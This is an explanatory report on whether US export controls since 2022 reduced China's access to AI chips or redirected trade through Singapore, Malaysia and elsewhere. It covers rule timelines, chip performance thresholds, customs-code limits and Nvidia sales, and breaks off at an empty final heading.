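# Did US export controls reduce China's access to AI chips or redirect the trade through other countries?

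## What did the United States restrict, and when?

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before selling the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) to China. For most of that time officials have reviewed applications on the presumption that they would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rules to limit the computing power available to China for weapons design, military planning, surveillance and the training of large AI models.

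Over the same years, sales of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates rose steeply, and US prosecutors charged several groups with smuggling chips to China through other countries. Some observers conclude that the controls mostly redirected the trade, while others point to Chinese AI companies' complaints about chip shortages. Both can be right, since the controls may reduce China's supply and also shift part of the remaining trade to other routes.

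Testing either view takes a "before" and an "after", and these differ from chip to chip because BIS has rewritten its rules repeatedly.

### AI chips, AI servers and the companies behind them

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. The best-known kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market. AMD sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres.

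None of these companies manufactures its own chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge chipmaking capacity, according to the think tank IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

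Most buyers do not want a loose chip. They want an AI server, a computer that typically holds eight AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Assemblers such as Foxconn and Supermicro build these machines, many of them in Asia. BIS controls a server that contains a restricted chip as well as the chip by itself, so installing the chip in a computer does not free it from the licence requirement. ("Restricted chip" here means an AI chip that needed a US licence to go to China at the date under discussion. The set changes over time.)

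### Why US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An Nvidia chip can be made and sold without ever entering the United States. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, an assembler nearby puts it into a server, and the server goes straight to the customer. BIS regulates such sales through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security created a version of this rule for AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It applies to a chip that meets three conditions. The chip must exceed the performance thresholds. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product. The seller must also know that the chip, or a computer containing it, is bound for China. TSMC's factories depend on American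 equipment, and chip designers depend on American software. *Where the Chips Fall*, an overview from the Washington research centre CSIS, lists Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA among the leading equipment makers, and Synopsys and Cadence among the leaders in design software. In practice, every advanced chip TSMC makes for Nvidia therefore meets the second condition.

The licence requirement also applies after a chip's first sale. A distributor in Singapore that wants to send a restricted chip on to China needs a US licence, just as Nvidia would. Sending goods on from the country that first imported them is called re-export, and it may be legal or illegal. The weak point is that Nvidia and the server assembler rely on the customer to declare the destination. A customer who lies can turn a lawful sale to Malaysia into diversion, which means sending goods to a user or place other than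 the declared one.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent each number in the calculation. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length puts both on one scale. In an example BIS gave in 2022, a chip reaches a score of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

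For Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, the sum is

989 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 = 15,824,

or roughly 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data. BIS tells exporters to leave that shortcut out.

Dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's gives its value in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak computing speed. The table lists this value for the chips that matter most in the dispute, based on the manufacturers' specifications.

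| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.0 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.0 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
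| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.0 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 1.3 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.3 | Licence needed; refusal presumed |

The H100-equivalent is a convenient but somewhat crude unit because it measures peak arithmetic performance and ignores memory. The H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, but it moves data between memory and processor faster than an H100 does, and that speed often matters more than arithmetic when a company runs a finished model for its users. Estimates in this unit therefore understate how useful the H20 was to Chinese buyers, at least for that kind of work.

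### The rules and their dates

| Measure | Announced | In effect | Chips that changed status | Destinations that changed status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 for chips | A100, H100 and others above both a speed and a data-link threshold | China |
| October 2023 rule | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023; earlier for Nvidia's main products | A800, H800 and other chips above new TPP and density thresholds | China, Macau and 43 further countries; Chinese-owned companies elsewhere |
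| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Formally 13 January 2025, with compliance due on 15 May; BIS dropped it on 13 May | None in practice | None in practice; the plan was a worldwide licence requirement |
| H20 licence requirement | 15 April 2025, by Nvidia | 9 April 2025 | H20 | China |
| H20 easing | July 2025 | First licences in August 2025 | H20, still restricted but with licences available | China |
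| H200 rule | 8 December 2025 by President Trump; 13 January 2026 by BIS | 15 January 2026 | H200, MI325X and weaker chips, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review | China and Macau |
| May 2026 clarification | May 2026 | A clarification of existing requirements | No new class of chip | Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China |
| November 2026 rule | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | No new class of chip | Data centres anywhere that serve Chinese companies on a large scale; Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand |

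For export-control purposes the United States counts Hong Kong as part of China throughout, although customs statistics list it separately.

In late August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed licences to export the A100 and H100 to China, and Nvidia disclosed this within days. BIS announced the first rule on 7 October. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), mentions such company-specific restrictions from the preceding months. A study that treats October as the start of the controls therefore counts some of their effect in the "before" period.

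The rule restricted a chip only if it both scored 4,800 or more on the measure that BIS later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore sold versions with slower links. The A800 was an A100 with its link cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 altered in the same way. Both kept the computing speed of the originals, so until the autumn of 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy chips with the same TPP as the restricted ones. Slower links make it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, so the rule had some effect, but it barely reduced the computing power available per chip, measured in H100-equivalents.

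**October 2023.** BIS closed this gap with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead, it added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 fell under the strictest control if its density reached 5.92. A middle tier covered data-centre chips that scored somewhat lower, which exporters could ship to China only after notifying BIS and waiting for its review.

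Nvidia designed the H20 around these thresholds. The middle tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or higher. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. It met neither condition, so Nvidia sold it in China without a licence.

The rule also extended the licence requirement to countries that BIS groups together over concerns about national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. CSIS counts 43 of them beyond China, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. BIS presumed approval for most buyers in these countries, but it presumed refusal for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and such a company needed a licence wherever in the world it took delivery. Singapore and Malaysia stayed outside the group, so for three more years a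 Singaporean or Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could still import an H100 without a US licence.

The requirement officially took effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October, almost four weeks earlier, the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to the company's main data-centre chips.

**January to May 2025.** The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for different tiers of countries. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), it took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion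 Rule* (2025). The licence requirement therefore never applied to any shipment, but it may still have moved trade, since for four months importers in Malaysia, for instance, had reason to order before the deadline.

In April 2025, the government restricted the H20 by letter, as it had the A100 and H100, without publishing a new threshold. Nvidia received the letter on 9 April and disclosed it on 15 April. In July, Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences, and the first were issued in August. This short closure is a useful test because it affected one chip in one market, with little warning.

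President Trump said on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS carried this out in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Case-by-case review now applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits narrowly include AMD's MI325X and exclude the B200. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer as a result. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips over a network.

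The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse license applications for shipments to China from anywhere else, and for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that an H200 made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States before reaching China, and that it incurs a 25% US tariff, which President Trump imposed on 14 January. Legal sales to Chinese buyers therefore began to appear in US trade statistics, whereas earlier sales shipped directly from Asia had not.

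These sales also needed import approval from Beijing. Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s for China in early March 2026 while it waited for that approval, according to IFP, and announced a restart later that month. Low sales in early 2026 therefore do not measure the effect of US restrictions alone.

A May 2026 clarification concerned Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad. A November 2026 rule addressed the rental of computing power and shipments to countries with a high risk of diversion. The administration announced it in BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), using "super intelligence" as its term for AI. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had remained in the regulations for eighteen months after it was abandoned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)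 describes the uncertainty this had caused about which parts of the older guidance still applied. The November rule is too recent for published trade figures to reflect it.

Announcement dates matter as much as effective dates because buyers respond to news. When companies complained in 2022 about the lack of notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese users time to stockpile equipment and components. CSIS reports significant stockpiling in China anyway. Stockpiling raises imports just before a rule and lowers them just after, so comparing the months on either side exaggerates the rule's lasting effect.

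### Four possible results

A Chinese company that can no longer buy the chip it wants may end up in one of four positions.

The company may have less computing power, and so train smaller models, train fewer of them, or serve fewer users. BIS intended this result, but it is the hardest to observe because nobody records purchases that did not happen. Measuring it requires an estimate of what the company would have bought without the controls.

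A Chinese buyer may obtain the chip through **smuggling**, which here means physically moving restricted chips into China in breach of US rules. Smugglers often send the chips through a transit country on the way to China. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over ALX Solutions, a California company that allegedly sent chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, the company was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in the case. The transit country's trade statistics may show such chips as ordinary imports.

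A Chinese company may also use chips abroad. It can rent time in a Malaysian data centre and work there over a network, which is known as remote access, or it can set up a foreign subsidiary that operates its own servers. This is not smuggling, because the chips stay outside China. Until the November 2026 rule, BIS had no general licence requirement aimed at remote access, although in that rule it asserts that some earlier arrangements were already unlawful, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable. BIS knew of the practice by October 2023, when its rule cited credible public reports of Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres outside China. This is good evidence that redirection had begun by 2023, but the rule gives no quantities.

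The last possibility is **replacement by weaker or Chinese chips**, where the company buys H20s while they are legal, or processors from Huawei and other Chinese designers. How far this can go depends partly on separate US controls. Since October 2022 BIS has also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese AI chips need. IFP estimated in March 2026 that one million H200s would give Chinese AI companies about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year, which implies Chinese production of around 250,000 H100-equivalents.

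An invented example shows how the four results fit together. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would have bought 100 units of computing power and installed all of it in China. With controls, they get 40 units from weaker chips that remain legal, 10 from extra Chinese chips, 15 from chips smuggled through other countries and 15 from servers rented abroad. That totals 80 units, so the controls reduced access by 20 and redirected 30 through other countries. Neither the transit countries' customs records nor the total inside China would show both effects on its own.

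The example leaves out that Chinese companies with customers in South-East Asia would have rented or built some data centres there anyway, to be near their users. Only the additional computing abroad that the controls caused counts as redirection. Similarly, Chinese chips that buyers would have chosen anyway do not count as an effect of the controls.

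## What can customs data show about AI chips?

A chip shipped to China through Singapore or Malaysia should leave a customs record at each border. When a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, customs data show only the server's import into Malaysia, and that entry would be the same if the user were Malaysian. Customs data can therefore help trace redirected goods, but they reveal almost nothing about Chinese use of chips in other countries. They are also weak evidence of a reduction in China's computing power, because they measure dollars, and the amount of computing a million dollars buys differs greatly from one chip generation to the next.

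### From a customs form to a trade figure

Importers and exporters, or their agents, file customs declarations that give the value of the goods, the partner country and an HS code, the international customs number used to classify products in trade statistics. Statistics offices add up the declarations by month, product and partner country, and most send their totals to Comtrade, a United Nations database.

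Countries share the first six digits of an HS code and add their own digits after that. Most international data stop at six digits, according to *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by US Federal Reserve economists (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026). Six digits are too few to separate AI hardware from other computer equipment. The published totals also don't include chips' total processing performance, so nobody can use them to separate restricted chips from unrestricted ones.

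### What each code catches

De Soyres and colleagues measure AI trade with the first three codes in the table below. The other two belong to heading 8542, which covers integrated circuits, the trade term for chips.

| HS code | Scope | AI hardware it includes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Nvidia DGX servers; whole racks of AI servers | Also includes ordinary servers and some motherboards |
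| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Nvidia HGX baseboards, which carry several linked AI chips | A residual category with many unrelated devices |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Graphics cards; incomplete AI servers | Also includes parts for any office or gaming computer |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | AI chips shipped loose | Omits chips already fitted to a card or server |
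| 8542.32 | Memory chips | High-bandwidth memory shipped separately | Also includes ordinary memory |

Customs code 8471.50 covers a wide range of hardware. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection confirmed that code for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 trays with four GPUs in each (*The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, 2026). In July, it put a small AMD motherboard for gaming, graphics and AI under the same code (*The tariff classification of a motherboard from China*, 2026). Counting units instead of dollars therefore does not help much, since one unit may contain 72 powerful GPUs or a single modest one. The code also excludes machines that customs officers regard as complete computers or computer systems, which have their own codes.

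Whether customs classifies a product as a machine or a part depends on how finished it is when it reaches the border. The AI company SambaNova imported a server chassis without its AI processors, memory and interface cards. Customs officers classified it as a part under code 8473.30 because it could not work in that state, according to *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022). If an assembler moves the last stage of its work to another country, trade can shift between codes while the number of AI chips stays the same.

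The customs codes for chips are probably the least useful for tracking AI chips. The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs within 8542.31, but imports under it are far lower than TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. De Soyres and colleagues suggest that most GPUs cross the border inside graphics cards or servers. The rest of 8542.31 includes many processors unrelated to AI, so Chinese imports under 8542.31 could fall because of weak demand for phones or rise because of demand from almost any branch of electronics.

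American officials faced the same problem when they drafted the January 2026 tariff on certain AI chips. Their legal definition names codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 but adds technical limits, as the accounting firm EY (2026) explains. One set of limits, reproduced by the customs broker Gomsa (2026), requires a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and a minimum memory bandwidth. The H200 falls inside that performance range. Customs officers can check individual shipments against these limits, but the monthly totals don't show researchers which goods meet them.

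Estimates of "AI trade" vary with the list of codes. The World Trade Organization counts roughly 100 product lines, which made up about 15% of world goods trade in the first half of 2025, while the three Federal Reserve codes made up about 2%. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses 32 codes, which range from chips to the machines that make them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* describes how the economist Michael Waugh used a language model to sort more than 18,000 American product codes and found 645 that were highly relevant to AI, including cooling and electrical equipment. The three-code list is the best of these for tracking chips that reach China, though it still combines restricted chips with many other goods.

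Some widely quoted figures are even less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* relies on public Taiwanese data that go no further than the four-digit heading 8471, which counts cheap laptops and Nvidia servers together.

### Origin, free zones and Hong Kong

Suppose a Singaporean distributor buys a server made in Taiwan and resells it to a company in China. Taiwan records an export to Singapore, and Singapore records an export to China, but China may record an import from Taiwan. Under international guidelines, countries should list imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination, and the resale does not change the server's origin. A researcher who looks for imports from Singapore in China's figures could therefore miss the shipment.

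The United Nations recommends that import statistics include the country of consignment, meaning the country that sent the goods, as well as the country of origin. China collects both, according to the UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019). Anyone using a Chinese import table needs to know which of the two it lists.

A server can keep its origin even when it is assembled in another country. In the GB300 case, workers in Mexico fitted Taiwanese trays into racks and added cooling, power and networking equipment. The US customs agency still treated the finished racks as Taiwanese for trade duties, because the trays do the essential processing. Both the trays entering Mexico and the racks entering the United States fall under customs code 8471.50, so a world total for that code counts the trays twice.

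These recording rules can produce very large gaps without any wrongdoing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds a difference of about $10.2 billion between American and Mexican figures for US semiconductor exports to Mexico in 2024. Its paper *The re-export puzzle* (2026) attributes the difference to the United States having imported many of the chips from elsewhere before sending them on.

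Countries differ in how they count goods in free zones and bonded warehouses, where companies can store goods before paying import duty. Some count goods on entry, while others wait until the goods leave for the domestic market. Trade statistics usually exclude goods that only change ships or planes in a country. A chip could therefore pass through two transit countries in the same way but appear in the figures of only one.

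Adding Hong Kong's imports to mainland China's can count the same goods twice. Re-exports make up about 90% of Hong Kong's exports, and the mainland is one of the main destinations. If Hong Kong imports a server for $1 million and a trader sends it to Shenzhen, both Hong Kong and the mainland record an import, and adding the two gives $2 million for one machine. The correct total subtracts Hong Kong's re-exports to the mainland. De Soyres and colleagues publish a combined series for China and Hong Kong but do not mention this subtraction in their notes, so the series may overstate imports.

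Many countries do not publish the data this correction requires. The OECD reports that only about 30% of countries give the value and destination of their re-exports, and about 20% also give the origin. It has built a database that estimates the missing flows and assigns them to the country that made the goods. This method suits research on who produces what, but it has a serious drawback for research on diversion, because reassigning a server from Singapore to Taiwan removes the stop in Singapore that the researcher wanted to find.

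### False declarations

All of this assumes companies describe their goods honestly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cites press interviews in which Chinese chip sellers described relabelling shipments as tea or toys. Such a shipment isn't recorded under any code for computer equipment, so no adjustment to those codes will recover it.

Other false declarations distort the statistics less. In June 2026, Malaysian officials announced that they had stopped 72 AI servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, on their way to another Asian country. The sender had declared them as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). If that description had put them under 8473.30, they would have been missing from 8471.50 but still counted in the three-code total, provided that the sender declared their true value. The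 case is good evidence that false declarations occur on this route, but one seizure cannot show how common they are.

### Billing addresses are not shipping addresses

Nvidia's accounts also give figures by country, but these count sales instead of shipments. In 2025 the company still sorted its revenue by the customer's billing address. Fortune (2025) reported that, on this basis, revenue for the quarter that ended in July was $2.8 billion for China and $10.1 billion for Singapore. Nvidia said, however, that products billed to Singapore were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

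Nvidia now reports revenue by where the direct customer is headquartered. Nvidia (2026) reports almost $4.0 billion from China, including Hong Kong, for the same quarter on this basis. Singapore no longer has its own line, but all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together account for $0.96 billion, so at least $9.1 billion of the sales billed to Singapore must have come from customers headquartered outside Singapore.

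The newer method does not show where the chips went either. A direct customer may be a Taiwanese assembler whose servers end up in Texas, and a Chinese company may take delivery in Malaysia. Nvidia warns that the shipping location and the final customer may differ from the headquarters location. A chart that joins the old series to the new one will also show a jump caused only by the change in accounting.

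### How mirror statistics work

**Mirror statistics** compare what one country records as exports with what its partner records as imports. Investigators use them to look for missing or mislabelled goods, but they must first remove the innocent causes of a gap. The UN Statistics Division demonstrates the procedure with Canada's imports from China in 2016:

1. Compare the published totals. Canada recorded imports of $48.6 billion, while China recorded exports of $27.3 billion, a gap of $21.3 billion.
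2. Check that both countries count goods in free zones and value them in the same way. Importers' figures usually include international freight and insurance, while exporters' figures leave them out. Canada leaves them out of its import figures too, so this case needed no adjustment.
3. Find the goods that came through other countries. About $20.7 billion of Chinese-made goods had reached Canada from somewhere else, around four-fifths of them from the United States.
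4. Adjust for timing and for re-exports. Goods in transit between reporting periods accounted for about $0.2 billion, and China's exports included a further $0.2 billion of foreign-made goods.
5. Compare again. Canada's adjusted figure was $27.7 billion and China's was $27.2 billion, which left only $0.5 billion to explain.

The method works less well for single products. For mobile phones, the adjustment reduced the gap from $1.97 billion to $687 million, but for video game consoles it increased the gap from $304 million to $590 million. When such gaps remain, the UN Statistics Division advises going back to the original customs declarations, which outside researchers rarely have. Confidentiality can also interfere, because some countries withhold detailed figures that would expose a single company's business, according to *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries* (2023), a British government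 guide.

For AI servers, freight is unlikely to explain much of the gap between two countries' trade figures. The machines seized in Malaysia were worth about $180,000 each, so even an expensive flight would add only a small percentage. Differences in timing and classification are more likely causes. *Bilateral trade asymmetries*, a conference paper on trade among Asia-Pacific economies, cites a rule of thumb that a discrepancy of up to 20% is small. The rule is rough at best, but it is a reason not to read much into a gap of 10%.

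Even a large gap between export and import records that remains after every adjustment does not measure smuggling. A buyer in Shenzhen can accurately declare a server that was exported in breach of US rules. If the exporter also declared it accurately in the transit country, the two sets of records will match. Conversely, someone may misstate the value of legal goods to save tax, which creates a gap unrelated to US controls.

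### Taiwan and the United States in July 2025

Trade between Taiwan and the United States is a useful test of customs data because companies shipping AI servers on this route have no reason to hide them from US export controls. The figures come from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, which contains the data tables for the note by de Soyres and colleagues.

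| HS code | US imports from Taiwan ($ billion) | Taiwanese exports to the US ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 8.94 | 3.86 | +5.08 |
| 8471.80 | 1.02 | 4.63 | −3.61 |
| 8473.30 | 2.96 | 4.79 | −1.83 |
| **Total** | **12.92** | **13.28** | **−0.36** |

A researcher who looked only at code 8471.50 would find that the United States reported importing more than twice as much from Taiwan as Taiwan reported exporting to it, leaving $5 billion of servers unaccounted for. The other two codes show almost exactly the opposite gap, so the combined totals differ by less than 3%. American importers probably declared as processing units many of the goods that Taiwanese exporters had declared as other units or as parts, which could have happened without either side doing anything improper.

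The pattern also changes over time. In 2024, the two countries' figures for 8471.50 were nearly identical, at $15.9 billion each, but their figures for other codes differed. Taiwan recorded $31.8 billion under 8471.80, while the United States recorded $6.7 billion. Under 8473.30, the United States recorded $25.0 billion and Taiwan recorded $6.8 billion. A correction based on the 2024 data would have been badly wrong for July 2025.

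Even with the three codes combined, the American and Taiwanese figures can differ widely in a single month. In February 2024, the United States recorded $1.9 billion and Taiwan $3.5 billion. In January 2025, the United States recorded more, with $5.1 billion against Taiwan's $3.7 billion. The figures match better over longer periods, differing by about 13% for the whole of 2024 and 3% for the first seven months of 2025. Part of the 2024 difference may come from goods that American importers declared under a fourth code. The close match in 2025 could be partly due to errors that cancelled out, for instance if the American figures included Taiwanese-origin racks assembled in Mexico.

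A gap between Malaysian and Chinese records under one customs code could arise because the two countries classify the same goods differently. It would be evidence of diversion only if it persisted across many months and after combining related codes, and if researchers could rule out differences in how the two countries record origin and transit.

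## How did direct sales to China change after each rule?

The value of AI-related hardware entering China fell in 2023, reached a new high in 2024 and stayed close to a quarter of the world total until at least July 2025. Nvidia's sales of AI chips to Chinese customers continued after the first rule, collapsed after the second, recovered with the H20 and then stopped almost completely in April 2025. The two records differ partly because the customs codes used for the hardware figures also cover a lot of other equipment. Chinese buyers also paid far more for each unit of computing power after October 2023, so spending became a poor measure of how much computing power they bought.

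### Imports by China and Hong Kong

China and Hong Kong imported $66.4 billion of goods under the three computer codes in 2022, $57.6 billion in 2023 and $98.1 billion in 2024, based on the sum of monthly figures in the Federal Reserve's series. Their share of world imports under those codes was 23.9%, 23.1% and 25.0%. In the first seven months of 2025, after which the series ends, they imported $80.3 billion, or 24.9% of the world total.

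A large change in AI chip sales can easily go unnoticed in the import total, so the steady share doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Nvidia's revenue from all customers headquartered in China, including sales of gaming chips, was $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025, only about a quarter of the import total for almost the same period. Most of the imports must therefore be other goods under the same codes or goods counted twice in Hong Kong.

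The table compares the same months in successive years, which removes seasonal swings such as the dip around the Lunar New Year.

| Rule | Periods compared | Change in imports, China and Hong Kong | Change in imports, rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | January–September 2022 and 2023 | −22% | −13% |
| October 2023 rule | January–September 2023 and 2024 | +69% | +54% |
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | May–July 2024 and 2025 | +23% | +51% |

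China's imports fell further than the rest of the world's after the first rule, even though Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800. After the second, much stricter rule, China's imports grew faster than the rest of the world's. Only the H20 requirement both closed off a major product and was followed by a clear drop in China's share, from 25.5% in May–July 2024 to 21.8% a year later. Other things were changing too, above all the worldwide boom in AI spending, so the gaps between the columns are not estimates of the rules' effects.

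### Stockpiling before a deadline

China's and Hong Kong's imports rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, the largest jump in the series, just before the US government restricted the H20. They then fell to $12.1 billion in April and $9.4 billion by July. American imports of the same goods also rose in March, but only by a third.

A simple example shows how far such early orders can distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a country would normally import $10 billion a month before a rule and $8 billion a month after it. The true fall is $2 billion. If buyers bring forward $3 billion of purchases by a month, the statistics show $13 billion before the rule and $5 billion after it, a fall of $8 billion. In general,

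measured fall = true fall + 2 × purchases brought forward,

because the same purchases raise the first number and lower the second.

The estimated effect of the H20 restriction depends heavily on which months are compared. China's imports halved between March and July 2025 but rose by 7% between February and July. The first comparison makes the restriction look devastating and the second makes it look ineffective, but neither gives a sensible estimate of its effect.

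By a rough estimate, H20s could account for most of the March jump. Imports that month were about $10.1 billion above the average for January and February. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the whole quarter from February to April, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*. But customs officers value whole servers, which cost more than the chips inside them. The research group Epoch AI cites a 2023 analysis in which the eight chips in an H100 server cost $195,000 and the complete machine about $270,000. Eight H20s cost only around $90,000. If the rest of the machine costs the same $75,000 or so, customs officers would value the servers containing $4.6 billion of H20s at more than $8 billion.

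That would account for most of the jump only if nearly all of the quarter's sales arrived in March. Some of the increase probably had another cause. For example, interest in AI surged in China after the success of the AI company DeepSeek in January 2025, which may have raised orders regardless of any expected restriction.

Imports changed less around the earlier rules. They rose by $0.9 billion in October 2023, the month BIS published its second rule, and fell by $1.2 billion in November. There was no temporary rise in October 2022, which fits BIS's decision to give buyers almost no notice.

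Stockpiling also delays a rule's effect on a company's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, so a company that received a large order of chips in March 2025 could still be using them in 2028 or later. When sales fall, China's stock of chips grows more slowly long before it starts to shrink.

### Exports from the United States and Taiwan

McKinsey's *Exploring export controls* uses US export statistics to argue that tighter controls have not reduced chip exports to China, and notes that the rules covered only a narrow subset of chips and tools. Its chart combines chips with the materials and machines used to make them. By that measure, US exports to China fell from more than $20 billion in 2021 to about $16 billion in 2023 and 2024.

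A fall of a fifth or more is weak support for the claim that exports held up. More importantly, the series is a poor measure of AI chip sales because it combines them with sales of every other kind of chip and of machinery. Nvidia's chips also went to China directly from Asia until the H200 rule, so American exports could have stayed level while China lost its whole supply of them, or fallen while that supply continued.

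Taiwanese exports under the three computer codes to all countries except the United States fell by a third between the first and second quarters of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. The timing fits the end of H20 shipments. But the figure also includes exports to Malaysia, Japan, the European Union and others, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was in sales to China.

### The A800, H800 and H20

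Nvidia's accounts are the best public record of direct sales because the company dominates the market and reports AI hardware separately from at least some of its other business.

For the first year of controls, the A800 and H800 largely replaced the A100 and H100 in China. Nvidia began shipping both in late 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that together they made up about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until the October 2023 rule. China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales over the same period. The October 2022 rule therefore left direct sales largely intact, and most Chinese buyers had little reason to look for another route if they could accept slower links between chips.

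The second rule ended those sales. The journalist Lim (2024) reported that by early 2024 China provided only a mid-single-digit percentage of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Lim also wrote that Chinese companies were less interested in Nvidia's downgraded chips because cheaper Chinese products had come closer to them in performance. This may explain some of the weak sales in early 2024, but the H20 soon sold well.

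Nvidia launched the H20 in February 2024. Analysts quoted by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s that year, for more than $12 billion, and Epoch AI also uses this figure. From February to April 2025, H20 sales of $4.6 billion made up about 12% of the $39.1 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported.

After the licence requirement took effect, Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s planned for that quarter, and it wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments. From May to July it sold no H20s to customers based in China, according to Nvidia (2025), though it sold about $650 million of them elsewhere.

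This is the clearest case of a US rule cutting direct sales. Sales of one product fell from $4.6 billion to zero in one quarter, and the $2.5 billion of lost shipments makes weak demand an unlikely explanation. The accounts cannot show whether the same customers then found other chips in China, smuggled chips in, or rented computing power abroad.

Sales did not recover after the United States eased its restrictions. In August 2025, Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s over the next three months if political obstacles cleared (Fortune, 2025). It sold about $50 million. VectorShift's notes on Nvidia's November earnings call attribute this to geopolitical problems and stronger competition inside China. By then Beijing was also discouraging purchases, so the lack of H20 sales after July 2025 does not reflect American policy alone.

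### Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers

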